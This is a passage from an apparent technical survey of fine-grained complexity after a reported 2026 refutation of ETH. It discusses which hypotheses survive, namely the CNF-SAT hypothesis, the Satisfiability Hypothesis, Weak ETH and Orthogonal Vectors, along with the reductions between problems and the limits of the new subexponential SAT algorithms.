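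Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, use an existing trick that avoids the branching. For each long clause they add a selector, a new variable s that may be true only if every literal in the clause is false. Short clauses such as (not s or not a), where a is a literal in the long clause, enforce this. Each true selector multiplies an assignment's contribution to the count by −1. If the long clause is true, s must be false and the contribution is unchanged. If the clause is false, s can take either value, and the two contributions cancel. The signed total is therefore the number of assignments that satisfy the original formula. To get it from ordinary counts, one adds a chain of variables that records whether the number of true selectors is even or odd, then subtracts the odd count from the even one.

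A formula with m clauses of any width thus becomes two 3-SAT formulas with fewer than n + 2m variables each. Anthropic's algorithm counts the solutions of both in subexponential time if m grows more slowly than n√(log n)/log log n. This bound is barely more than linear. Ignoring hidden constants, √(log n)/log log n is about 1.5 for n = 2^100 and 7.5 for n = 2^10000.

### Polynomially many clauses

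Now suppose the formula has n² clauses. Branching produces roughly 2^((n/k) log n) formulas, so the width k must be about (log n)/ε to keep their number below 2^(εn). Any other polynomial number of clauses changes only the constant factor in k. Width reduction therefore leaves formulas of width C log n for some constant C, and the question is how the new running times depend on k.

The exponent in the running time of Anthropic's algorithm grows with the clause width k, as k² in the bound for n variables and as k in the bound for m clauses. Wu and Wang quote the theorem with the same hidden constant for every k. The bound in n beats exhaustive search only while k is below roughly the fourth root of log n. For n = 2^10000, that root is 10, but width reduction leaves clauses with 10,000 literals or more. The bound in m is no better, because at width log n its exponent is of order m√(log n),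 which exceeds n once there are as many clauses as variables.

According to Dias and Lima, OpenAI's paper does not state its constants, so how they depend on k is unclear. In its weaker interpolation bound, the divisor (log n)^(1/(2k)) is practically 1 at k = log n. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) states that for a better running-time bound of the form f(k)·2^((1−δ(k))n), up to a fixed polynomial, δ(k)n − log f(k) must stay above a fixed fraction of n when k is about log n. Anthropic's bound does not meet this condition, nor does what is known of OpenAI's.

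The old algorithms are therefore still the best for wide clauses. At logarithmic width, they save on the order of n/log n in the exponent. This makes them faster than exhaustive search by a huge factor, but the saving becomes a smaller fraction of n as n grows.

The CNF-SAT hypothesis, that CNF-SAT with polynomially many clauses of any width needs time 2^(n−o(n)), remains open. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues trace a version of it to Marek Cygan and colleagues in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026). That version allows any number of clauses, m, and excludes running times of the form 2^((1−ε)n)·m^(O(1)). The factor m^(O(1)) is essential because a formula can have exponentially many clauses, and reading it could then take longer than 2^((1−ε)n).

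Some evidence that wide clauses are hard also comes from outside the study of SAT, from Clique, the problem of finding k vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. Under the standard conjecture FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm solves Clique on graphs with N vertices in time F(k)·N^c, where F is any computable function and c is a constant independent of k. Numbering the vertices in binary lets us write Clique as a CNF formula, with k log N variables to encode the k chosen vertices and clauses of width 2 log N to forbid each pair of vertices that is not joined. For k = 10 and a million vertices, the formula has 200 variables and clauses of 40 literals.

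If CNF-SAT had an algorithm with running time 2^(o(n)), up to a polynomial in the input length, then for each k the exponent would be below n/k = log N on large enough formulas, so the exponential factor would be at most N. Smaller formulas would take time that depends only on k. Clique would then have an algorithm of the kind that FPT ≠ W[1] rules out, provided that the threshold for "large enough" is computable. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, credits this bound for CNF-SAT to a 2003 paper by Liming Cai and David Juedes. The bound does not depend on ETH, so the refutation does not affect it.

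But it is much weaker than the CNF-SAT hypothesis. It rules out only subexponential time, so it would allow an algorithm that runs in time 2^(n/100), and the formulas in the argument may have far more than polynomially many clauses. Still, it is a reason not to expect the new algorithms to extend easily to clauses of unlimited width.

### Circuits, formulas and branching programs

Circuit-SAT asks whether some input makes a given Boolean circuit output true. A reduction to 3-SAT gives each gate a variable and adds clauses that force the variable to equal the gate's output. If z is the output of an AND gate with inputs x and y, the clauses are (not z or x), (not z or y) and (z or not x or not y). A circuit with n inputs and s two-input gates becomes a 3-SAT formula with n + s variables and a few clauses per gate.

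The new algorithms solve this formula in time 2^(O((n+s)/√(log(n+s)))). This is subexponential as long as s grows more slowly than n√(log n), so circuits of linear size have a subexponential satisfiability algorithm, however deep they are. With the selector trick, Wu and Wang also cover AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. This takes at most n + 3s variables but lowers the limit on the number of gates by a factor of log log n, to about n√(log n)/log log n.

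With n² gates, the exponent would be about n²/√(log n), which is far worse than exhaustive search. The same calculation applies to Boolean formulas, which are circuits whose gates each feed at most one other gate. It also applies to branching programs, which are directed graphs that compute a yes-or-no function by following edges labelled with the values of input variables, because each node amounts to "if x is true, take this result, otherwise that one" and needs only a few gates. Neither company's bound is therefore useful for formulas, branching programs or circuits of arbitrary polynomial size. Brunner and colleagues do not discuss these problems among their replacements for ETH.

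The number of extra variables also explains why the refutation did not speed up every NP-complete problem. Fortnow pointed out on Computational Complexity that translating Subset Sum or the Traveling Salesman problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables to improve on their best algorithms, which take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n time. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes how some graph problems that ask for a connected set of vertices narrowly miss the limit. The natural way to express connectivity is to have each of the n vertices point to its parent in a tree, which takes about log n bits per vertex and so on the order of n log n variables in total. The new method can handle only around n√(log n).

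### Which hypothesis implies which

For satisfiability of CNF formulas, Boolean formulas, branching programs and circuits, one can assume that instances of polynomial size need time 2^(n−o(n)). A CNF formula is a special case of a Boolean formula. One can rewrite a Boolean formula built from AND, OR and NOT as a branching program of about the same size, and a branching program as a circuit. A fast algorithm for circuits would therefore be fast for the other three problems too. The hypothesis for CNF formulas is thus the strongest and the one for circuits the weakest, and each implies the next in the order listed.

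| Problem assumed to need time 2^(n−o(n)) | Where the new algorithms are still subexponential |
|---|---|
| A special family of CNF formulas of width about log n | Nowhere: the formulas have more than order n² clauses |
| CNF-SAT with polynomially many clauses | Fewer than order n√(log n)/log log n clauses, or width below about the fourth root of log n |
| SAT for polynomial-size formulas | Fewer than order n√(log n) gates |
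| SAT for polynomial-size branching programs | Fewer than order n√(log n) nodes |
| SAT for polynomial-size circuits | Fewer than order n√(log n) gates |

Nobody has proved any of the converse implications. The parity of n variables shows why it is hard to get from formulas back to CNF. A Boolean formula with about n² gates can test whether an odd number of the variables are true, but a CNF formula on the same variables needs 2^(n−1) clauses. Adding new variables would avoid needing so many clauses, but it would also increase n, so a bound that depends on the exact exponent would not carry over.

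The special family in the top row comes from the self-referential K-SAT exhaustive-search hypothesis, proposed by Wen Fang, Ke Xu and colleagues. It concerns formulas of width (1 + ε) log n. A clause of this width excludes only one assignment in n^(1+ε), so leaving few or no satisfying assignments takes on the order of n^(2+ε) random clauses. The family consists of such formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment, along with copies in which an altered clause excludes that assignment too. The hypothesis is that no deterministic algorithm can tell the two kinds apart in time 2^((1−δ)n), for any fixed δ above 0.

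Zhou uses this assumption to recover lower bounds for comparing strings. It seems needlessly risky, since an algorithm could exploit the peculiar structure of these formulas and be useless on others. Zhou's reductions require only that the number of clauses be polynomial, so the CNF-SAT hypothesis would work just as well.

A lower bound is safer when its reduction can start from a problem further down the table. Branching programs matter because their satisfiability problem reduces to edit distance. *The Primal Pathwidth SETH* (2024) studies a related hypothesis based on a formula's pathwidth instead of its number of variables. The new algorithms do not refute that hypothesis either.

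### The Satisfiability Hypothesis

Lower bounds that came from ETH never needed an exponent as precise as 2^(n−o(n)). For these, Brunner and colleagues propose to go back to a hypothesis that is nine years older than ETH. In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt defined the power index of a problem as the infimum of all α for which some algorithm solves inputs of length L in time O(2^(L^α)). They conjectured that CNF-SAT has power index 1. This is the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), and Brunner and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a statement about 3-SAT called Weak ETH:

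- SH: for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves CNF-SAT on inputs of length L in time O(2^(L^(1−ε))).
- Weak ETH: for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in time O(2^(n^(1−ε))).

The length L is the number of variables plus the number of clauses plus the total number of literals. The new algorithms divide the exponent by roughly √(log n), but refuting Weak ETH would require dividing it by n^ε for some fixed ε > 0. For n = 2^1000, √(log n) is about 32, while n^0.01 is 1024.

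One direction of the equivalence is easy to prove. Building each clause of a length-L CNF formula from two-input OR gates and giving each gate a variable produces a 3-SAT formula with O(L) variables. An algorithm that refutes Weak ETH therefore also refutes SH.

The other half is harder, because a 3-SAT formula on n variables can have on the order of n³ clauses. A CNF-SAT algorithm with running time 2^(L^0.9) might then take 2^(n^2.7). The usual sparsification lemma produces up to 2^(εn) formulas for a fixed ε, which is too many, so the proof lets ε shrink as n grows. For any small δ, this gives 2^(O(n^(1−δ))) formulas with O(n^(1+Cδ)) clauses each, where C is a constant. For example, if C = 10 and δ = 0.01, there are 2^(O(n^0.99)) formulas of length about n^1.1, and the algorithm takes about 2^(n^0.99) time on each. The total time is still 2^(O(n^0.99)). The saving in the exponent has dropped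 from 0.1 to 0.01, but any fixed saving is enough to refute Weak ETH.

Pasin Manurangsi had published the sparsification argument for 3-SAT, under the name Almost-ETH, the day after OpenAI's announcement, and a group at the University of California, San Diego, extended it to k-SAT for every fixed k. SH, Weak ETH and the k-SAT version of Weak ETH are therefore equivalent for every fixed k ≥ 3. Brunner and colleagues also prove the equivalence for every NP-complete problem in a large class of Boolean constraint problems that Thomas Schaefer classified in 1978, and for randomized algorithms, using randomized versions of the hypotheses.

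A similar equivalence holds for counting. #SH is the hypothesis that no algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a CNF formula in time O(2^(L^(1−ε))), for any ε > 0. Weak #ETH is the same hypothesis for 3-SAT, with n in place of L, and the two are equivalent. SH implies #SH, because counting a formula's satisfying assignments also determines whether it has any. #SH is therefore the safer assumption, and it is useful for problems such as 2-SAT, where finding a solution is easy but counting solutions is hard. The number of satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula is the difference between the counts for two 2-SAT formulas that are larger only by a constant factor. Under #SH, therefore, no algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a 2-SAT formula in time O(2^((n+m)^(1−ε))) for any ε > 0.

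### A lower bound restated

The planar Hamiltonian Cycle problem is to decide whether a network drawn without crossings has a closed route that visits every vertex exactly once. A known reduction translates a 3-SAT formula with s variables and clauses in total into such a network with N = O(s²) vertices. An algorithm that solved the problem in time 2^(O(N^0.49)) would therefore solve 3-SAT in time 2^(O(s^0.98)), which would contradict SH. The same calculation excludes 2^(O(N^(1/2−ε))) for every ε > 0. In general, if a reduction from 3-SAT produces instances of size N, where N is about s^b, SH excludes running times of 2^(O(N^(1/b−ε))).

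ETH gave a slightly stronger result, which excluded running times of 2^(o(√N)). Known algorithms solve the problem in time 2^(O(√N)), so this settled the running time up to the constant in the exponent. Under SH, the power of N in the exponent is still 1/2, but nothing excludes an algorithm that runs in time 2^(√N/log N). This is a small loss for someone who wants to know roughly how hard the problem is.

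The loss is larger where researchers cared about logarithmic factors. In k × k Clique, the vertices form a grid with k rows of k vertices, and the task is to find a clique with one vertex from each row. Trying every choice takes k^k = 2^(k log k) steps, and ETH implied that no algorithm could take 2^(o(k log k)). SH excludes only 2^(O(k^(1−ε))). A 2^(O(k)) algorithm would be a major advance on exhaustive search, but it would solve SAT only in time 2^(O(s/log s)), which is compatible with SH. Szeider has therefore proposed assuming the old bound for k × k Clique as a separate hypothesis.

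A more precise version of SH would recover some of what is lost. Brunner and colleagues cite a family of hypotheses by Xiaoyu Li, each stating that CNF-SAT has no randomized algorithm with running time 2^(L/(log L)^c) for a given constant c. The new algorithms refute these hypotheses for c below 1/2 and leave them open for c of 1/2 or more. But even a slight improvement in the known method would refute the hypothesis with c = 1/2, and SH doesn't require choosing a value of c.

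SH can replace ETH but not SETH. If edit distance had an algorithm with running time N^1.9, the old reduction would solve k-SAT in time 2^(0.95n). That would have contradicted SETH, but it is consistent with SH because 0.95n is still proportional to n. Keeping a quadratic lower bound requires a hypothesis of the kind in the table.

Neither kind of hypothesis seems to imply the other. An algorithm with running time 2^(L^0.9) would refute SH and beat exhaustive search on circuits with n^1.1 gates, where the exponent would be about n^0.99. For circuits with n² gates, the exponent would be n^1.8, and exhaustive search would still be faster. An algorithm that solved CNF-SAT with polynomially many clauses in time 2^(n/2) would refute the CNF-SAT hypothesis but not SH. Cygan and colleagues had already noted that the usual way of deriving ETH-style bounds from such a hypothesis is unavailable, because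 there is no suitable sparsification lemma for clauses of unlimited width.

### Gasarch's proposal

In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), William Gasarch of the University of Maryland suggested replacing ETH with the weaker hypothesis that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time O(2^(n^c)), "or something else like it." SH is the same statement for every c below 1, so it implies Gasarch's version. A 3-SAT algorithm with running time 2^(√n) would refute SH, but Gasarch's hypothesis could still hold for some c below 1/2.

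However, nobody knows which c to use. In the planar example, the proposal would imply only that the problem needs more than 2^(N^(c/2)) time for some unspecified c. This excludes quasipolynomial time, meaning 2 to a fixed power of log N, but does not show that any particular algorithm is close to optimal. The proposal is still a natural boundary, because if it were false, 3-SAT would have an algorithm with running time O(2^(n^c)) for every c above 0. Every problem in NP would then have a subexponential algorithm, because a small enough c would offset any polynomial increase in the number of variables from reducing the problem to 3-SAT.

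### Could the replacements fall too?

The evidence for SH is mostly that nobody has refuted it, and the same was true of ETH. Gasarch's post reproduces his notes from two years earlier on why people believed ETH and two other well-known conjectures. His reasons were that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, and his own opinion. All three conjectures were refuted in October 2026. For the one about finding three numbers that sum to zero, he proposes a new conjecture with exponent 1.5, to hold "until AI gives" an algorithm with exponent 1.499999. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), which uses Weak ETH, acknowledges that theorists still disagree about whether that hypothesis is reasonable.

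The methods behind the refutation seem unable to go that far, but the evidence for this is limited. Majdoddin proved that a class of algorithms modelled on Anthropic's, in which two balanced ways of merging the network compete, can divide the exponent by at most a power of a logarithm, so they never reach 2^(n^(1−c)) for any fixed c above 0. The theorem does not cover methods that combine three or more groups in a more complicated way. Dias and Lima found a limit of 2^(c√n) for the simpler form of interpolation, but that is much faster than needed to refute SH. A theorem of Scheder and Talebanfard about PPSZ gave SETH similar support, but a different kind of algorithm still refuted SETH.

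*Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* offers a more modest defence. The reduction behind its lower bounds would still turn a faster geometric algorithm into a faster algorithm for a version of 3-SAT. Since the refutations of ETH needed sophisticated algebra, improving the geometric algorithm would presumably also be difficult. This argument was fair when the refutations took 60 pages of tensor methods, but it is somewhat weaker now that Mazor and Pass have found the elementary proof that Cook reported in late November.

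The hypothesis for polynomial-size circuits has a better defence, because refuting it would prove a lower bound that complexity theorists have sought for decades. Williams proved that even a small improvement on exhaustive search for such circuits, by more than any polynomial factor, would show that some problems in NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) have no polynomial-size circuits. Santhanam's *Ironic Complicity* describes how Williams applied the same connection to a restricted class of circuits, using a new satisfiability algorithm for the class to prove that it cannot compute everything in NEXP. This is a reason to expect a refutation of the circuit hypothesis to be hard to find, but not quite a reason to think the hypothesis is true. The refutation of ETH has also led to new circuit lower bounds, including those of Wu and Wang, and nobody took that prospect as evidence for ETH.

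Brunner and colleagues plan for the possibility that SH fails, and do not argue that it is safe. If CNF-SAT had an algorithm with running time 2^(O(L^α)) for some α below 1, researchers could still conjecture that its power index is at least some smaller constant β. If the power index were 0, they could ask for the smallest c such that time 2^(O((log L)^c)) suffices. A finite c would give every problem in NP a quasipolynomial algorithm.

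Comparing problems by their power indices seems the most useful reply, because a reduction can relate two indices without any hypothesis. The reduction from 3-SAT to planar Hamiltonian Cycle proves that the power index of planar Hamiltonian Cycle is at least half that of 3-SAT. A new algorithm that lowers the index for 3-SAT would weaken the bound for planar Hamiltonian Cycle, but this inequality would still hold.

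## Is Orthogonal Vectors still hard?

Researchers derived most of the SETH-based quadratic lower bounds through one intermediate problem, Orthogonal Vectors (OV). Given N vectors of zeros and ones in d dimensions, the task is to decide whether two of them are orthogonal, meaning that no coordinate is 1 in both. Comparing every pair takes about N²·d steps.

Using two lists and taking one vector from each is often convenient. This version is no harder than the one-list version, because we can append the coordinates 1, 0 to every vector in the first list and 0, 1 to every vector in the second, then merge the lists. Two vectors from the same original list are then never orthogonal.

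The OV hypothesis is the claim that OV has no truly subquadratic algorithm. Nobody has refuted it, but SETH was the main reason for believing it. The remaining support depends on how fast d grows with N.

### From a formula to two lists of vectors

Ryan Williams published the reduction from SAT to OV in 2005. It takes a CNF formula with n variables and m clauses and splits the variables into two halves. Each of the 2^(n/2) assignments to the first half becomes a vector with one coordinate per clause, which is 0 if the assignment makes the clause true and 1 otherwise. The assignments to the second half become vectors in the same way. A vector from the first half and a vector from the second are both 1 in a coordinate exactly when neither assignment makes that clause true, so they are orthogonal exactly when the combined assignment satisfies the formula.

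Zhou illustrates the construction with the four-variable formula (x1 or y1) and (not x1 or y2) and (x2 or not y1). Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, the complete lists are:

| x1, x2 | Vector | y1, y2 | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 101 | 0, 0 | 110 |
| 0, 1 | 100 | 0, 1 | 100 |
| 1, 0 | 011 | 1, 0 | 011 |
| 1, 1 | 010 | 1, 1 | 001 |

Setting x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 makes the second and third clauses true but not the first, so the vector is 100. Setting y1 = 1 and y2 = 0 makes only the first clause true, so the vector is 011. These vectors are orthogonal, so the two choices together satisfy the formula. Setting x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 also gives 011, which shares two ones with the vector for y1 = 1, y2 = 0, so this combination makes exactly two clauses false. Five of the 16 pairs are orthogonal, matching the formula's five satisfying assignments.

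With 40 variables, each list has 2^20 vectors, about a million, and comparing all pairs takes 2^40 comparisons, the same as trying all assignments. An OV algorithm that took N^1.9 steps would need only 2^38, a quarter as many. The gain grows with the number of variables n, and for 400 variables it is a factor of 2^20, about a million. Writing down the lists takes little time by comparison, 2^(n/2) steps times a polynomial.

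For k-SAT, the vectors can be very short. The sparsification lemma first reduces the formula to formulas with at most Cn clauses each, and since n = 2 log₂ N, the vectors have at most 2C log₂ N coordinates. SETH therefore implied that OV needs nearly quadratic time even when the dimension is only a constant multiple of log₂ N.

### Why the new SAT algorithms do not solve it

Using the new SAT algorithms for OV would require a reduction from OV to SAT, but a small formula cannot encode an arbitrary list of vectors. Two lists of 2^20 vectors in 60 dimensions contain about 126 million bits. A 3-SAT formula on 40 variables is a selection from about 82,000 possible clauses, so about 82,000 bits can describe it, and almost no pair of lists of that size comes from such a formula.

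One could make the formula bigger, either by lengthening the clauses or by adding variables. With clauses of width 2 log N, 2 log N variables are enough to identify a pair of vectors, and one clause can exclude each pair that is not orthogonal. But building this formula already requires comparing every pair to find the ones to exclude. With at least N variables, the formula can encode the vectors themselves, but the new algorithms would then take time 2 to the power of roughly N/√(log N), far longer than the N² time of the obvious algorithm for OV.

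If the lists come from a k-SAT formula with fixed k, and one still has the formula, the SAT algorithm now solves OV in time 2^(o(n)) = N^(o(1)), which is less than the time needed to read the lists. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, confirms that nobody knows how to turn the new SAT results into a faster algorithm for OV in general.

Another algorithm from October 2026 comes closer to OV. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, compute selected entries of the product of an N × d matrix and a d × N matrix. If the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second are the vectors of an OV instance, each entry of the product is the number of ones a pair shares, and the question is whether any entry is 0. For d up to N^(1/18), the algorithm computes any N²/√d chosen entries in about N²/d^0.063 steps,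 which is fewer than it takes to write down the full product. It skips operations that contribute only to unwanted entries, but in OV any of the N² entries might be the 0, so all of them are needed. The paper opens by listing seven problems that had long resisted improvement, and its method speeds up all of them except CNF-SAT and OV.

### The best known algorithms

The fastest known algorithm for OV takes time N^(2−1/O(log(d/log N))). Amir Abboud, Williams and Huacheng Yu found a randomized version in 2015, and Timothy Chan and Williams later removed the randomness, according to *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (July 2026). Alman and Vassilevska Williams still gave this as the best running time in October, as did Chukhin in November.

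The algorithm cuts each list into groups of s vectors and tests, for each pair of groups, whether some vector in one is orthogonal to some vector in the other. A randomly chosen polynomial with few terms gives the right answer with high probability. Evaluating the polynomial for all (N/s)² pairs of groups means multiplying a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one. If the polynomial has at most about (N/s)^0.17 terms, fast matrix multiplication does this in little more than one step per pair of groups, so the total time falls by a factor of about s². But the number of terms grows with s and d, which limits s to N^(1/O(log(d/log N))).

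When d = c log N for a constant c, the algorithm is truly subquadratic, but its exponent approaches 2 as c grows. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would be 1.9 for c = 2^10 and 1.99 for c = 2^100. If d is a power of log N, the algorithm still saves a factor larger than any power of log N but smaller than any fixed power of N. For the vectors from a formula with n² clauses, the algorithm cuts the exponent of 2^n by about n/log n, which the old SAT algorithms already achieved. If d is a fixed power of N, the saving shrinks to a constant factor.

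For short vectors, *Faster Algorithms for k-Orthogonal Vectors* (Dürr, Kipouridis and colleagues, 2026) gives a randomized algorithm that takes time 1.25^d·N, up to logarithmic factors, and uses computer-aided evaluations to improve this to 1.16^d·N. The second bound is below N² when d is less than about 4.6 log N, or roughly 90 coordinates for a million vectors. This does not contradict the OV hypothesis, which allows d to be any constant multiple of log N.

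### Low and moderate dimension

There are two versions of the OV hypothesis, and it now matters a great deal which one a lower bound uses:

- Low dimension: for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves OV in c log N dimensions in time N^(2−ε).
- Moderate dimension: for no ε > 0 does an algorithm solve OV in time N^(2−ε) times a polynomial in d.

*More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) states the moderate version slightly differently, saying that OV in N^δ dimensions cannot be solved in time N^(2−ε) for any ε, δ > 0. The two statements are equivalent. An algorithm with running time N^(2−ε)·d^a takes N^(2−ε/2) steps when d is N^(ε/(2a)). Conversely, suppose an algorithm solves OV in N^δ dimensions in time N^(2−ε). Shorter vectors can be padded with zeros, and for longer ones exhaustive search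 takes N²·d steps, which is at most N^(2−ε)·d^(1+ε/δ).

The low-dimension hypothesis is the stronger of the two, because an algorithm that is fast in moderate dimension is also fast in low dimension. However, there could be a truly subquadratic algorithm for vectors of length c log N, with the same ε for every c, whose running time grows too steeply with c to be useful for longer vectors. The low-dimension hypothesis would then be false, but the moderate-dimension one might still be true.

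The moderate version still follows from the CNF-SAT hypothesis. Suppose an algorithm solved OV in time N^1.9·d^5. A formula with n² clauses of any width gives vectors with n² coordinates, so the algorithm would decide satisfiability in time 2^(0.95n)·n^10, which the CNF-SAT hypothesis rules out. Clause width affects only the time needed to fill in the coordinates, so the new algorithms for fixed width do not undermine the argument.

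Researchers knew well before 2026 that the moderate version does not need all of SETH. *SETH Says* (2018), a paper on comparing curves, derives it from a weaker hypothesis. The paper also covers lists of different lengths N and M, for which the bound rules out algorithms running in time (NM)^(1−δ) times a polynomial in d. Splitting the variables unevenly produces such lists. For example, splitting 40 variables into 10 and 30 gives lists of about a thousand and a billion vectors, and there are still 2^40 pairs.

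Abboud and colleagues observed that the vast majority of lower bounds based on OV need only the moderate-dimension hypothesis, because the dimension affects only lower-order terms. The main exceptions are bounds for approximation, where an algorithm may return an answer that is off by some factor. Those bounds use the low-dimension hypothesis.

### What supports the low-dimension hypothesis?

Williams's reduction from CNF-SAT no longer gives evidence that Orthogonal Vectors is hard. Each vector has one coordinate per clause, so an instance of dimension c log N comes from a formula with (c/2)·n clauses. CNF-SAT with linearly many clauses, of any width, now has a subexponential algorithm. Every low-dimension instance that the reduction can produce therefore comes from an easy formula, and no hypothesis about a harder kind of CNF formula can repair the argument.

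A different reduction might do better, but it would have to turn formulas with n² or more clauses into vectors with only a constant times n coordinates, without making the lists much longer, and nobody knows how to do this. Zhou uses a special family of formulas with slightly more than n² clauses to obtain hard instances in polylogarithmic dimension (a fixed power of log N), and notes that this does not settle the case of dimension O(log N).

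Dürr and colleagues derived a lower bound for k-OV, the version of the problem with k lists, from another assumption, the Set Cover Conjecture. The conjecture roughly states that covering d elements with as few of the given sets as possible takes close to 2^d time. If it holds, then for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-OV in 2^((1−ε)d) time multiplied by a polynomial in N. The bound limits how the time can depend on d but allows any power of N, so it does not help to show that OV needs quadratic time.

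Unconditional lower bounds for OV exist only in restricted models of computation, such as the constant-depth circuits that Chukhin studies. Outside those models, the evidence that OV is hard is that nobody has found a fast enough algorithm, which is much like the old evidence for SETH. The saving of every known OV algorithm shrinks to zero as c grows. The savings for k-SAT used to shrink in the same way as k grew, but that pattern reflected only the methods people had tried.

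### What a fast OV algorithm would have implied

Abboud and colleagues looked for reasons to believe that OV is hard that did not depend on SETH. They showed that a fast algorithm for OV would also lead to faster algorithms for satisfiability of sparse threshold circuits and for finding cliques in weighted or unweighted hypergraphs, two problems on which researchers had made little progress.

A threshold gate outputs true if at least a given number of its inputs are true. Abboud and colleagues proved that if SETH fails, there is a single ε > 0 such that satisfiability for constant-depth threshold circuits with cn wires can be solved in time 2^((1−ε)n), whatever the depth and the constant c. The result extends to circuits of slightly more than logarithmic depth if CNF-SAT with unlimited clause width has a 2^((1−ε)n) algorithm, as it would if OV were easy in moderate dimension. This seemed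 surprising in 2018 because, for some of these circuits, no known algorithm beat exhaustive search by more than a polynomial factor.

The presumed hardness of satisfiability for threshold circuits with linearly many wires is no longer evidence that Orthogonal Vectors is hard. A threshold gate with f inputs can be replaced by O(f) two-input gates that add up the inputs in binary and compare the total with the threshold. A threshold circuit with cn wires is therefore equivalent to an ordinary circuit of linear size, and linear-size circuits now have subexponential satisfiability algorithms at any depth. Abboud and colleagues had suggested that sceptics of SETH start by looking for faster satisfiability algorithms for these threshold circuits, because any refutation of SETH would implicitly provide them, as the 2026 algorithms did. This also removes one argument for the low-dimension hypothesis,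 which was that a fast algorithm in low dimension would refute SETH and so give faster satisfiability algorithms for constant-depth threshold circuits.

The result about cliques is more robust. In an h-uniform hypergraph, each hyperedge is a set of h vertices, and a k-clique is a set of k vertices in which every h vertices form a hyperedge. An ordinary graph is the case h = 2. Exhaustive search for a k-clique takes about n^k steps on n vertices.

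The connection with OV is easiest to see without weights. The reduction uses k lists, each with one vector per vertex. The vectors have a coordinate for every way of placing h vertices that do not form a hyperedge into h of the lists, one in each. In each of those h lists, only the vector of the vertex placed there has a 1 in that coordinate. In the other lists, every vector has a 1. If we pick one vector from each list, the chosen vectors all have a 1 in some coordinate exactly when their vertices include h that do not form a hyperedge. Placements that repeat a vertex also count as non-hyperedges, which forces the k vertices to be different. A k-clique therefore corresponds to a choice of vectors with no coordinate that is 1 in all of them.

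We can turn this into OV with two lists by multiplying every combination of vectors from the first k/2 lists coordinate by coordinate, then doing the same with the rest. This gives N = n^(k/2) vectors on each side. For h = 3 and k = 60, N is n^30 and the dimension is about n³, or N^0.1. An OV algorithm that took N^1.8 steps in this dimension would find a 60-clique in n^54 steps instead of n^60. A larger k makes the dimension a smaller power of N, but still a power of N, so the argument supports only the moderate-dimension hypothesis.

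Abboud and colleagues added a preliminary stage for weighted cliques, where the task is to find a k-clique whose total weight is minimum or equals a given value. This stage shrinks the weights by hashing, splits them into short blocks of bits, and finally removes them by exhaustive search, but it enlarges the hyperedges. Weighted cliques in a graph become unweighted cliques in a hypergraph whose hyperedges have up to four vertices.

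The hypotheses that finding weighted cliques in ordinary graphs takes close to n^k time are no longer evidence that Orthogonal Vectors (OV) is hard, because Alman and Vassilevska Williams have refuted them. For hypergraphs, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes time n^((1−ε_h)k) for every k > h, where ε_h is a positive constant that depends on h. Fischer therefore lists moderate-dimension OV among the problems whose lower bounds have lost their basis.

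That is correct for the hypothesis Fischer refuted, but the 2018 theorem gives a stronger result. If OV were easy in moderate dimension, a single ε > 0 would give an n^((1−ε)k) algorithm for k-clique on h-uniform hypergraphs for every h, provided that k is large enough. Fischer's saving may shrink to zero as h grows, so it is still possible that for every ε > 0 there is an h for which no such algorithm exists for any k. This would imply the moderate-dimension OV hypothesis.

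The same distinction applies to Max-h-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible in a formula of width h. Abboud and colleagues showed that a fast OV algorithm would solve it in time 2^((1−ε)n), with the same ε for all h. Fischer achieves 2^((1−δ_h)n), where the saving depends on h. Max-h-SAT is no longer hard for formulas with linearly many clauses, because a linear-size circuit can count the satisfied clauses and check whether there are enough. But a formula of width 10 may have on the order of n^10 clauses, and no uniform saving is known for such formulas.

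The moderate-dimension hypothesis thus has a second support besides CNF-SAT, but that support deserves less confidence than it did in 2018. Until this autumn, no known algorithm beat exhaustive search on 3-uniform hypergraphs. Now the claim is only that the savings vanish as h grows, which has the same form as SETH's claim that the savings for k-SAT vanish as k grows.

### Problems that stand or fall with OV

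A reduction from OV to another problem shows only that the other problem is at least as hard. Chen and Williams (2018), in *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors*, found reductions in both directions for a group of problems in low dimension. The inner product of two vectors of zeros and ones is the number of coordinates in which both are 1, so OV looks for a pair with inner product 0. Either all of the following problems have truly subquadratic algorithms, or none of them does:

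- OV itself
- finding a pair with the largest or smallest inner product, or with inner product exactly t
- finding a pair whose inner product is within a factor of 100 of the largest or smallest
- estimating, to within any constant factor above 1, the distance between the closest pair of points from two sets, or between the furthest pair in one set
- estimating the greatest Jaccard similarity between sets from two collections, where the similarity is the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union

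For the vector problems, "truly subquadratic" means that the same ε works for every constant c when the dimension is c log N. The distance problems allow longer vectors and several distance measures, including Euclidean distance.

Some of these problems look much harder than OV but, surprisingly, reduce to it. One is finding a pair of vectors with inner product exactly t in c log N dimensions. The reduction splits the coordinates into blocks of length s and guesses the inner product within each block. There are (c/s)·log N blocks with s + 1 possible values each, giving N^((c/s)·log(s+1)) guesses. For a large enough constant s, this is less than N^(ε/2), where ε is the saving in the exponent from the supposed OV algorithm.

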